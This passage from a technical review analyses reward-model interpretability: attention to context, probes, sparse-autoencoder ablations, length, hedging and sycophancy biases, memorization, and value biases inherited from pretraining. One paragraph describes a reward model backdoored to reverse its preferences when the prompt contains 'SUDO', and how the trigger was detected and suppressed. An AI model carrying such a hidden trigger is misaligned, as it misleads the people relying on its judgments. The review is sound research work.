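| 9–12 | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| 13–16 | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| 17–20 | 81% | 13% | 7% |
| 21–24 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 25–28 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model gives much attention to special tokens, some to the response and only a little to the context. The context's share is small, but it is at least as large as the response's in all but one group of layers. The context may still get less attention per token if it is longer. The middle marker alone gets 27 to 40% of the attention. It comes right after the context, so its vector can contain a summary of everything the user said, and a model that attends to the marker may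 be using the context indirectly.

Dou and colleagues also masked increasing shares of the context, starting from its beginning, and measured how often the model still ranked the two responses correctly. Accuracy was about 72% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it masked, 68.5% with 90% masked and 61.8% with 97% masked. They interpret this as a shortcut in which the model judges responses largely without using the conversation.

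The last few tokens of the context matter much more than the rest. Masking the first 90% lowered performance by 3.5 points, and masking another 7% lowered it by almost twice as much. In longer contexts, the parts that GPT-4o judged relevant to the quality of the responses were also most often near the end.

### Masking text that both responses share

The two sequences in an HH-RLHF pair have the same dialogue history, so masking it removes the same text from both. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to every reply in a friendly conversation and subtracts 5 in a hostile one. Its scores depend heavily on the history, but the gap between the two responses' scores doesn't, so masking the history would leave its accuracy unchanged. The masking test can detect sensitivity to the context only when it changes which response scores higher.

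Accuracy might also stay high because the conversation history contains little information about which reply is better. If one reply is rude and the other helpful, most people could choose between them without reading the conversation. To show that the model neglects useful context, a researcher would need to know how much accuracy people or a stronger model lose under the same masking.

Dou and colleagues also changed the context by hand. In one example, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a reply about meal preparation scores 3.06. When they changed the conversation so that the user asks how to reduce their environmental impact, the same reply scored 2.91. This small drop doesn't establish that the reward model ignores context. Adding a constant to the scores of all replies to one prompt leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't require an unsuitable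 reply in one conversation to score lower than a suitable reply in another.

A further test, on the RPR dataset, avoids both problems. In RPR, a change of scenario reverses which of two responses is better. The reward model reversed its ranking in only 19% of cases. A model that guessed independently in each scenario would succeed at least 25% of the time, so the ranking evidently depended mostly on the responses themselves. This is the study's best evidence that the model underuses context. However, Dou and colleagues regard RPR as outside the model's training distribution, so the model may fail less often in ordinary dialogues.

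### Late attention in wrong decisions

Zang trained a similar model on the same data but divided the whole sequence, prompt and response together, into ten equal stages. Attention grew fairly steadily from stage to stage when the model ranked a pair correctly, but rose abruptly in the later stages when it ranked a pair incorrectly. Zang also masked the stages from front to back and found that accuracy stayed stable at first, then fell sharply once more than 80% of the sequence was masked. He concludes that reward models focus too heavily on late tokens and lose the meaning of what came before.

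The masking stages cross the boundary between prompt and response, so "late in the sequence" may just mean "in the response". If the prompt has 400 tokens and the response has 100, masking the first 80% of the sequence removes the whole prompt and none of the response. Accuracy should stay fairly stable up to that point and then fall, because the mask starts to hide the only text that differs between the two sequences. A model that weighted every word of the response equally would produce the same curve. Testing for a preference for late text requires varying the position within the response, as the experiment with planted errors did.

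The attention spikes are correlated with wrong decisions but may not cause them, since wrong decisions may be more common in certain kinds of conversation. Dou and colleagues made a similar comparison on RMB, another benchmark for reward models, and conclude that the model attends more to the context when it is right. But the shares in each of their two maps add up to about 100% within the context, so the maps can't show how much attention the context gets in total. In the first 12 layers, the last tenth of the context got 17 to 24% of the attention within the context in wrong decisions and 12 to 14% in correct ones. The difference almost disappears in later layers.

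### Causal attention and early tokens

Zang attributes the late focus to causal attention, but theory suggests that causal attention alone has the opposite effect. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that it favors early positions in deep networks, because later tokens repeatedly draw on vectors that already contain information from earlier ones.

A sequence of three tokens can show the mechanism. Suppose every token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, and there are no residual connections. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mixture of all three tokens. The second layer replaces it with an equal mixture of the three tokens' current vectors. The first token's vector still contains only the first token, but half of the second token's vector now also comes from the first. The table gives each token's resulting share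 of the third token's vector.

| Number of layers | From the first token | From the second token | From the third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

No token in this example prefers early text, yet most of the information at the last token soon comes from the beginning.

Real transformers also have components that work against this. Many use rotary position encoding, which marks how far apart two tokens are and tends to reduce attention over long distances. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question and 20 documents, varied the position of the one containing the answer, and compared normal attention with a version in which the documents could not attend to each other. They found that causal attention generally favored distant documents, while rotary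 encoding favored nearby ones. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* adds residual connections to the analysis and finds that the combination often produces a U-shaped profile, in which the beginning and end have more influence than the middle.

A reward model may well be most sensitive to late text, as the Skywork model was in the planted-error test. But causal attention alone doesn't explain that sensitivity, and rotary encoding or the training data are better candidates.

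### Two attempts to correct the attention

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (β/2)(Z_chosen + Z_rejected) + (γ/2)(J_chosen + J_rejected)

Before training, GPT-4o marks the relevant parts of the context. Z is the average strength of the readout token's attention to these parts, and J measures how unevenly that attention is spread over them. The first new term rewards attention to the context, and the second stops the model from concentrating that attention on a few tokens. In the published formula, Z uses raw attention scores, before the softmax function turns them into shares, so raising all the scores equally would increase Z without shifting any attention. However, Dou and colleagues report that attention to the context did increase.

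Zang's remedy, interaction distillation, uses a small DeBERTa model as a teacher. The teacher, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reads both responses together and attends in both directions. During training, the method uses the reward model's internal vectors to calculate what its attention would look like without the causal restriction and with both responses visible. An extra loss term then penalizes differences between these simulated maps and the teacher's attention maps.

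Both studies used their reward models to fine-tune a language model with proximal policy optimization, then had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of a model fine-tuned using an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The table gives the win rates, leaving out ties.

| Task | AttnRM | Interaction distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63% | 60.7% |
| Harmlessness | 64% | 65.6% |
| Summaries | 68% | 62.0% |

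The gains on preference tests outside the training data were smaller. AttnRM raised average accuracy on four tests from 58.8% to 60.7%. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and doesn't target attention, reached 60.1%. Interaction distillation raised average accuracy on RMB and RewardBench from 64.8% to 68.1%. The largest gain was in Reasoning, from 61.4% to 67.2%.

These results make both methods worth considering, but they don't confirm the diagnoses. AttnRM gets additional information from GPT-4o, which marks the relevant parts with access to both responses and their labels. When Dou and colleagues dropped this step and encouraged attention to the whole context, the win rate on prompts like those in training fell from 63.8% to 57.5%. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of GPT-4o gave 62.6%, so the advantage doesn't come mainly from using GPT-4o as both assistant and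 judge. A comparison with attention to randomly chosen parts would show whether the parts need to be relevant.

After interaction distillation, the reward model still uses causal attention and reads each response separately, which is the supposed cause of the problem. If the model improves anyway, the architecture can't be the whole problem. The teacher's knowledge seems to help, because using a DeBERTa teacher without the training on sentence pairs lowered the average win rate in dialogue by 5.4 points.

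### What a linear probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's internal vectors. The researcher freezes the reward model, collects its vectors for many labeled responses and trains only the classifier. If the probe predicts the label well on new responses, the vectors contain information about that property.

Huo and colleagues trained linear probes on the readout token's final-layer vector. They tested six properties, each with about 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. In the easier version, every property has two labels, such as correct and incorrect. The table compares a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B with the study's baseline for the same language model.

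| Property | Baseline | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% |

Harmlessness improves most, and no reward model in the study ranks near the top on all six properties. Huo and colleagues conclude that training on preferences puts information about these properties into the vectors. How much the training contributes is uncertain, because they describe the baselines as reward models also trained on preference data. But their conclusion makes most sense if the baselines lack that training.

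High probe accuracy may also mean less than it seems to. Probes on five quite different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. This would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the probes always predicted it, in which case they would have learned nothing about complexity.

Even if a probe can predict a property perfectly from the final vector, the score may not depend on that property. Suppose the vector had just two entries, one for politeness and one for correctness, and the linear layer's weights were 1 and 0. A probe could predict correctness perfectly from the second entry, but the score would depend only on politeness.

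A probe's failure is more informative here. The score is a linear function of the final vector, so a linear probe could have the same weights as the linear layer that computes the score. The best possible linear probe must therefore separate correct responses from incorrect ones at least as well as any cutoff on the score. If that probe did no better than chance, no cutoff on the score would either.

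Huo and colleagues also try to identify which properties the model relies on when it scores a new response. They group the vectors of labeled responses into clusters and measure how close the new response's vector is to each cluster's center. If it is close to the harmlessness clusters, they infer that the score relies on harmlessness. But closeness to a center doesn't show how the linear layer uses the vector. In the two-entry example, changing the correctness entry would bring the vector closer to a different center without changing the score.

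Huo and colleagues used these distances during reinforcement learning to discard responses whose vectors were far from every center, assuming that their scores were unreliable. The resulting language model had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% without discarding and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random.

### Removing features and scoring again

A researcher can test whether a reward model's score depends on a feature by removing that feature from the model's internal vectors, letting the model finish its computation, and seeing whether the score changes. A sparse autoencoder helps find features to test. This network rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize.

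*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies this method to a reward model based on GPT-J, an older language model. The autoencoders found 32,000 features in each of six layers. One was active when a response said "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one such response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses. A reader commenting on the post counted the HH-RLHF training pairs in which only one response contained "https://". That response was rejected in 940 pairs and chosen in 199, so the model may have learned the penalty from this imbalance. Removing the features rarely accounted for the whole difference in score, so the model must have used other information as well.

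*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses newer reward models and directly compares reading information from internal representations with removing it. GPT-4o paraphrased pairs of responses, changing the words to which the score was most sensitive, until the reward model reversed its ranking. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's data, a small classifier given the autoencoder's features told original pairs from paraphrased ones with 94.6% accuracy. The same type of classifier reached only 50.9% when given the model's raw vectors averaged over the response. The autoencoder computes its features from those raw vectors before averaging, so the vectors did contain the information. A failed probe on averaged vectors from a middle layer therefore doesn't show that information is absent.

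Suppressing the features that the paraphrases had activated too strongly restored only 29.5% of the reversed rankings, and it reversed 14.2% of the rankings that had been correct on the original pairs. The classifier may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style rather than whatever caused the reversal, and paraphrases that left the ranking intact would be a useful control. But the low restoration rate doesn't prove that these features don't affect the score, because the method suppresses only features that became more active and can't restore information that the paraphrase removed.

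The results were very different for a reward model with a backdoor, which another team had trained to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained the word "SUDO". The classifier detected the trigger with 92.7% accuracy, and suppressing the activated features restored 95.1% of the correct rankings. In this model, the features that revealed the trigger, or others active alongside them, affected the score.

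*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model instead of adding it afterwards, so a researcher can trace each score back to a small number of features. The researcher still has to work out what each feature represents.

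## Length, format, compliance and other surface features

A surface feature is a property that correlates with preference but isn't what makes a response good. A reward model that deducts points for web addresses is reacting to a surface feature. A polite opening is another example, though many surface features don't appear so early in a response.

| Feature | Where a reader can detect it |
|---|---|
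| Refusal, agreement with the user, hedging | Usually in the first sentence |
| Lists, jargon, vagueness, the style of a particular language model | Throughout the response |
| Length | Only at the end |

The opening of a response may suggest that the answer will be long, but it doesn't determine the final word count. A score can therefore depend heavily on surface features such as length without depending much on the opening.

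### Length

Length was one of the first surface features that researchers studied in detail. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that length correlates with the preference labels in training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) cites that paper among several studies that replaced the reward model with a simple metric for surface features. Language models fine-tuned with such metrics were often almost as good as those fine-tuned with a reward model.

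Developers have since selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this worked by comparing four recent reward models, three from the Skywork-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), with an older model based on DeBERTa. For each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should rank the original and expanded correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

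| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when it is much longer. The recent models favor shorter solutions instead, and their accuracy drops by 7 to 25 percentage points when the correct solution is much longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversed bias to overcorrection in the training data.

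Part of the loss could also come from the expanded solutions being worse. A solution padded to almost three times its length is harder to read, although it should still score higher than a wrong one. The eight-billion-parameter model that expanded the solutions might also have introduced mistakes, and Fein and colleagues describe checking only the original solutions.

On RewardBench 2, the same four recent models seem to favor longer responses, with rank correlations between length and score ranging from 0.27 to 0.47. But these correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect differences in the constant that a model can add to all of a prompt's scores without changing the pairwise loss.

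Fein and colleagues also calculated the correlation between length and reward among 64 responses to the same prompt, which matters for best-of-n sampling. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, it was between −0.06 and 0.13 for the recent models and 0.17 for DeBERTa. On GSM8K, it was close to zero for the recent models and 0.30 for DeBERTa. The recent models therefore have little overall preference for length among responses to the same prompt, even if they penalize extreme padding.

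### Hedges, agreement and the order of options

Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a short answer without changing the answer. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the rate at which the reward models ranked it above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9 points for DeBERTa and 23 to 31 points for the recent models.

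In most tests, the reward models strongly preferred direct wording to hedging, even though hedging should help a wrong answer because it is honest about the doubt. When both answers to a GSM8K question were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged one in only 0.7% of pairs. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

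Another test put the cue at the end, as a note stating low, medium or high confidence. Ideally, a reward model would score the high-confidence note highest on questions it can answer and a lower-confidence note highest on the rest. The correlation between the confidence level a model scored highest and its correctness ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They used only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred it 24% of the time, the AllenAI model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. These results show sensitivity to agreement, but the answers were too short to show whether agreement matters more at the beginning of a long response.

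The study also reports a "position bias" based on the order of the options in the prompt, not positions within the response. DeBERTa did best when the correct option came last, while the recent models tended to do better when it came first. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the first and last position on GSM8K, but did not differ on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks.

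### Removing a direction from the final vector

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. To correct for length, they collect the readout token's final-layer vectors for many long and short solutions to the same questions. They subtract the average vector of the short solutions from that of the long ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which points from short towards long. The correction removes the part of each new vector h that lies along p:

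h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

The strength α is normally 1. Since the score is h · w, the corrected score is:

r_corrected = r − α(p · h)(p · w)

Suppose the vector has two entries, length and correctness, and the weights are 0.5 and 1. A long, wrong response with the vector (4, 1) scores 3, and a short, correct one with the vector (1, 2) scores 2.5. If p is (1, 0), the correction removes the length entry, and the scores become 1 and 2. Setting the weight on length to zero would have the same effect. The correction only changes how information already in the vector affects the score, so it can't add knowledge the model lacks.

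p may contain more than length. The method works if the direction that separates long from short responses has little to do with quality, but it does harm if that direction also separates good responses from bad ones.

The correction removed most of the length bias in four of the five models (last column of the table above), but it helped Skywork-Llama-8B only slightly. The correction also reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to almost zero. Afterward, the models still scored direct wording higher on questions they could answer, and they usually scored the hedge higher on questions they couldn't. With several corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

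The practical benefit was smaller. In best-of-64 sampling on GSM8K, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other models changed by 0.2 points or less. On AlpacaEval, four of the five corrected models selected better responses than their uncorrected versions, as measured by length-adjusted win rate. The corrected AllenAI model did worse, with a win rate of 46%.

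Correction worked less consistently on other biases. The correction for option order greatly reduced DeBERTa's bias but had no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B in multiple-choice questions. For confidence notes, the full correction raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. It must have removed some useful information about confidence from Skywork-Llama-8B.

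The correction failed for sycophancy. A reward model can't simply ignore agreement, because agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right. On GSM8K, correcting the AllenAI model raised its agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. On questions the model got wrong without help, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%.

Fein and colleagues also consider sensitivity to model style too complex for this method. To measure style, they calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a response, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the response is especially typical of that model. The correlations with reward were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18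 to 0.37.

A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variance in the rankings. However, the responses were not matched for quality, and text typical of a capable language model may simply be better.

The evidence that style is harder to remove than length is also weak. Fein and colleagues trained a linear probe for each feature, removed the direction it had found, and trained a new one. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After the removal, the score fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style and from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length, so no more detectable information remained about style than about length.

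### What reward models memorize

A reward model may rank a training pair correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorized that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues separate the two by training the same model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each pair appears in 20 subsets and is missing from five. They hold out all of a user's pairs together, so that the model can't learn a held-out user's taste from that user's other choices. For each pair, they then calculate:

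memorization = average probability of the human choice when seen − average probability when held out

If models trained on a pair give the human choice an average probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it give 0.3, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.6. A value near zero can mean that models rank the pair correctly whether or not they trained on it, or that they fail in both cases, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyze the two averages separately.

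Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on two collections of real conversations. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models and ratings from 1 to 100. COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs, with all responses from one language model. Training lasted three epochs, longer than was best for accuracy, to make memorization visible. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 63% for PRISM and 69% for COMMUNITY.

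To explain the results, they annotated each response with 84 features, added the datasets' own information about users and models, and trained a small neural network to predict the three quantities. They used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that produced it. The table shows the average size of each group's contribution in PRISM.

| Feature group | Pair seen in training | Pair held out | Memorization |
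|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Difference between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviors | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Type of statement in the prompt and the first sentence | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

For held-out pairs, length and complexity contribute almost three times as much as the features from the prompt and the response's first sentence. This fits the idea that surface features can matter without appearing early in the response. However, it doesn't directly test position. The first-sentence classifier detects general types of statement, such as opinions or questions, and compliance is a separate feature group based on the whole response.

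All the features together explained 56% of the variance for seen pairs in PRISM and 63% in COMMUNITY. For held-out pairs, they explained 52% and 38%, and for memorization, they explained 39% and 33%. Surface features alone must explain less, because these totals include the users' ratings and backgrounds, which are not inputs to the reward model. Some of the unexplained variance is noise, since each held-out average comes from only five training runs.

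Memorization was strongest for pairs the user had rated very differently. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, because a good reward model would rank obvious pairs by general rules and memorize only the subtle ones. However, their loss for PRISM requires a larger score gap for pairs with a larger difference in ratings, so the loss itself produces part of this result. The loss for COMMUNITY has no such term and the pattern still appears, although there they had to estimate the difference from the choices of several users who saw the same prompt.

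These pairs may not have been easy, either. The probability of the human choice on held-out PRISM pairs hardly rose with the difference in ratings, except at the extremes. A user may rate two responses 95 and 5 for personal reasons that no general rule could predict, and a model can then fit the label only by memorizing it.

The language model that wrote a response had the largest influence in PRISM. The reward model doesn't receive the language model's name, but can detect its style. The reward model's average scores put the 21 language models in nearly the same order as the users' ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. When a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular model, the reward model did much worse on that pair if it was held out than if it was included in training. In COMMUNITY, where every response has the same source, the reward model instead memorized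 choices by users without education beyond secondary school. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, so Verhoeven and colleagues suspect an artifact of how the dataset was built.

The reward model did well on pairs where the chosen response complied with the request and the rejected one didn't, but it had to memorize pairs where users preferred a refusal. Similarly, the pairs it memorized most in PRISM often had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

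Verhoeven and colleagues say that the reward model overgeneralizes these cues, but a well-calibrated model would produce a similar pattern. Suppose users choose the longer response 60% of the time and nothing else predicts their choice. The best prediction for a held-out pair gives the human choice a probability of 0.6 if the longer response won and 0.4 if the shorter one did. If training on a pair raises this to 0.9 in both cases, memorization is 0.3 for pairs that follow the rule and 0.5 for the exceptions. The results therefore show that the reward model has learned the rule, but not that it gives the rule too much weight.

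A repetition with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Much larger reward models might behave differently.

### When people share the preference

People often prefer a list to a dense paragraph, so a reward model that scores lists higher may be reflecting their preferences accurately. To find out whether it favors lists more than people do, a researcher has to compare its scores with people's choices on responses that differ in little besides format.

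*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares human judgments with reward model scores for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be likely to affect both. In one jargon pair, for example, one version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the other says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models trained on Skywork data scored the same pairs.

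On average over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with the choices of a reward model, but the features differed widely. The reward models preferred lists about as often as people did and disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so this looks like a learned preference. Their preference for jargon and vagueness looks exaggerated or mistaken, because they chose the version with the feature far more often than people did and disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

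People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. But the models disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random choices, so they hadn't learned much about when people prefer sycophantic responses.

Some of the disagreement between a reward model and human judges comes from the judges. If each judge picks the better version 70% of the time, the majority of three judges picks it 78% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with the majority on 22% of pairs. Comparing one group of judges with another would show how much of the measured disagreement is noise.

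How often a model prefers a feature is also a poor measure of how strongly it prefers it. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data, the structured response was chosen in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. If structure were the only difference, the best score gap would be 0.64, the log odds of 65.5%. A reward model that added exactly 0.64 points for structure would have learned the data's preference perfectly, yet it would rank the structured version higher in every otherwise identical pair. To detect exaggeration, a researcher would need to compare the size of the gap with the log odds of people's choices, but Bharadwaj and colleagues compare only the rankings.

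This objection doesn't explain the result for jargon. The response with jargon won only 54.4% of the relevant training pairs, and people liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two responses. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary training data, so a reward model that gives higher scores for the jargon itself has learned to reward jargon instead of expertise.

The other studies judge preferences by different standards. Fein and colleagues use correctness, so they can count it as a mistake to prefer a short wrong solution over a long correct one, without relying on anyone's taste. This works for mathematics and factual questions but not for open-ended writing. Verhoeven and colleagues use people's original choices, but the responses in their pairs differ in many ways at once.

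Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them on new pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. After this training, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the new pairs taught the models to penalize these features even though the models had not favored them more than people did. Recent models may penalize long correct solutions for a similar reason.

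### Giving less weight to sensitive pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits responses to measure, during training, how much each pair's score gap depends on the chosen response's presentation. It then reduces the influence of pairs whose gap depends heavily on presentation.

Before training, a program makes several edited versions of each chosen response. It can remove headings and bullets, shorten repetitive text, replace confident phrases with neutral ones or delete an introduction such as "here is the solution". In mathematics and code, every number must stay. The edited versions don't become training examples. The current reward model only scores them, and the program calculates a sensitivity for each pair:

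sensitivity = average change in the score gap + μ × share of edits that reverse the ranking

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The constant μ sets the penalty for a reversal. If removing the bullets lowers the gap from 1.2 to 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.3, and the pair's Bradley-Terry loss is weighted by 0.7. If another edit changes a gap of 0.5 to −0.2 and μ is 0.5, the drop of 0.7 plus the penalty of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 1.2, and the weight falls to its minimum of 0.1.

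Liu and colleagues trained models with four and eight billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Compared with the ordinary loss, DynaCF raised the smaller model's accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1% and the larger one's from 72.2% to 74.2%. The gains were concentrated in the hard comparisons, where superficial cues are less reliable. On these, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is still only chance level. Its below-chance accuracy with the ordinary loss suggests that superficial cues were leading it to prefer the worse response.

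Weights also change the overall size of the updates, which had a large effect in the experiments with NormBT. Update size is unlikely to explain the gain, though, because accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, lower than with the ordinary loss, when Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training. Results improved steadily as they recalculated the sensitivities more often. A direct test would shuffle the current weights among the pairs in each batch.

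DynaCF makes no comparison with human judgments. It assumes that the edits leave a response's value unchanged, but outside mathematics and code an edited version needs to share only 55% of its tokens with the original. The method also tests only chosen responses, so it can miss pairs in which the rejected response has the misleading format. If people chose a recipe because its steps were numbered, the score should fall when the numbers are removed, but DynaCF would give that pair less weight.

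## What the pretrained language model contributes

A reward model can learn a preference from its training pairs, as the GPT-J model seems to have done with web addresses. But it starts from a language model already trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains, so some of its preferences may come from that earlier training.

Researchers have looked for inherited preferences by scoring one-word responses. Length and structure hardly matter in such responses, so the score mostly depends on which word is given as the answer.

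### Scoring the whole vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten leading open reward models to score possible answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each model, they scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, including emoji and fragments of code. Four of the models started from Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, and six from Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000.

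The table shows some of the highest and lowest scores from two of the models, which have the same developer and preference data but different base models.

| | GRM-Gemma2-2B | GRM-Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20) |
| Lowest | "Hitler" (−9.56), "murderers" (−9.50) | ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31) |

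The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in rejected responses. If so, this bias comes from the preference data rather than the base model, but they did not count how often the words appear in the training pairs.

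### High scores, low scores and the worst thing ever

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. The models also distinguished more finely between good answers than between bad ones. Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). In eight of the ten models, an extra point on this scale changed the model's score more among positive words than among negative ones.

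When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average, the models also became more sensitive to differences among negative words, but only five of the ten showed this reversal in sensitivity. Some answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well under both prompts.

Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators for the better response, rather than the worse one, makes reward models less sensitive to harmful text. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they changed the reward model's prompt, not the annotators' question. The partial reversal suggests that the asymmetry depends at least partly on the request in the prompt.

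More common words also tended to score higher, which might come from the base model's training to predict text. After Christian and colleagues controlled for positive and negative meaning, this effect was statistically significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

### Disagreement between reward models

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The data contain 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items, many with names longer than one token. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a similar prompt.

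The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. This means two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the users did so about 65% of the time. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. Users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The users are an imperfect standard because they are not a representative sample, but this gap is very large.

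The models' rankings matched the users' less closely for the items users ranked lowest, with a correlation of 0.08 for the lowest 100 items and 0.19 for the highest 100. Most models ranked "The Holocaust" well above last place, where the users had put it.

Christian and colleagues also tried to explain why some reward models scored the vocabulary similarly. Base model and RewardBench rank together accounted for 80% of the variation in similarity, with rank accounting for most of that. The three highest-ranked models all started from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so the effects of base model, size and rank are hard to separate, and the analysis is only weak evidence that the base model matters.

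### Agency and communion

Most of the same researchers studied the base model's influence more directly in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They measured two values that psychologists call the Big Two: agency, which concerns individual goals, and communion, which concerns relationships. Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each value, such as "success" and "freedom" for agency and "love" and "family" for communion.

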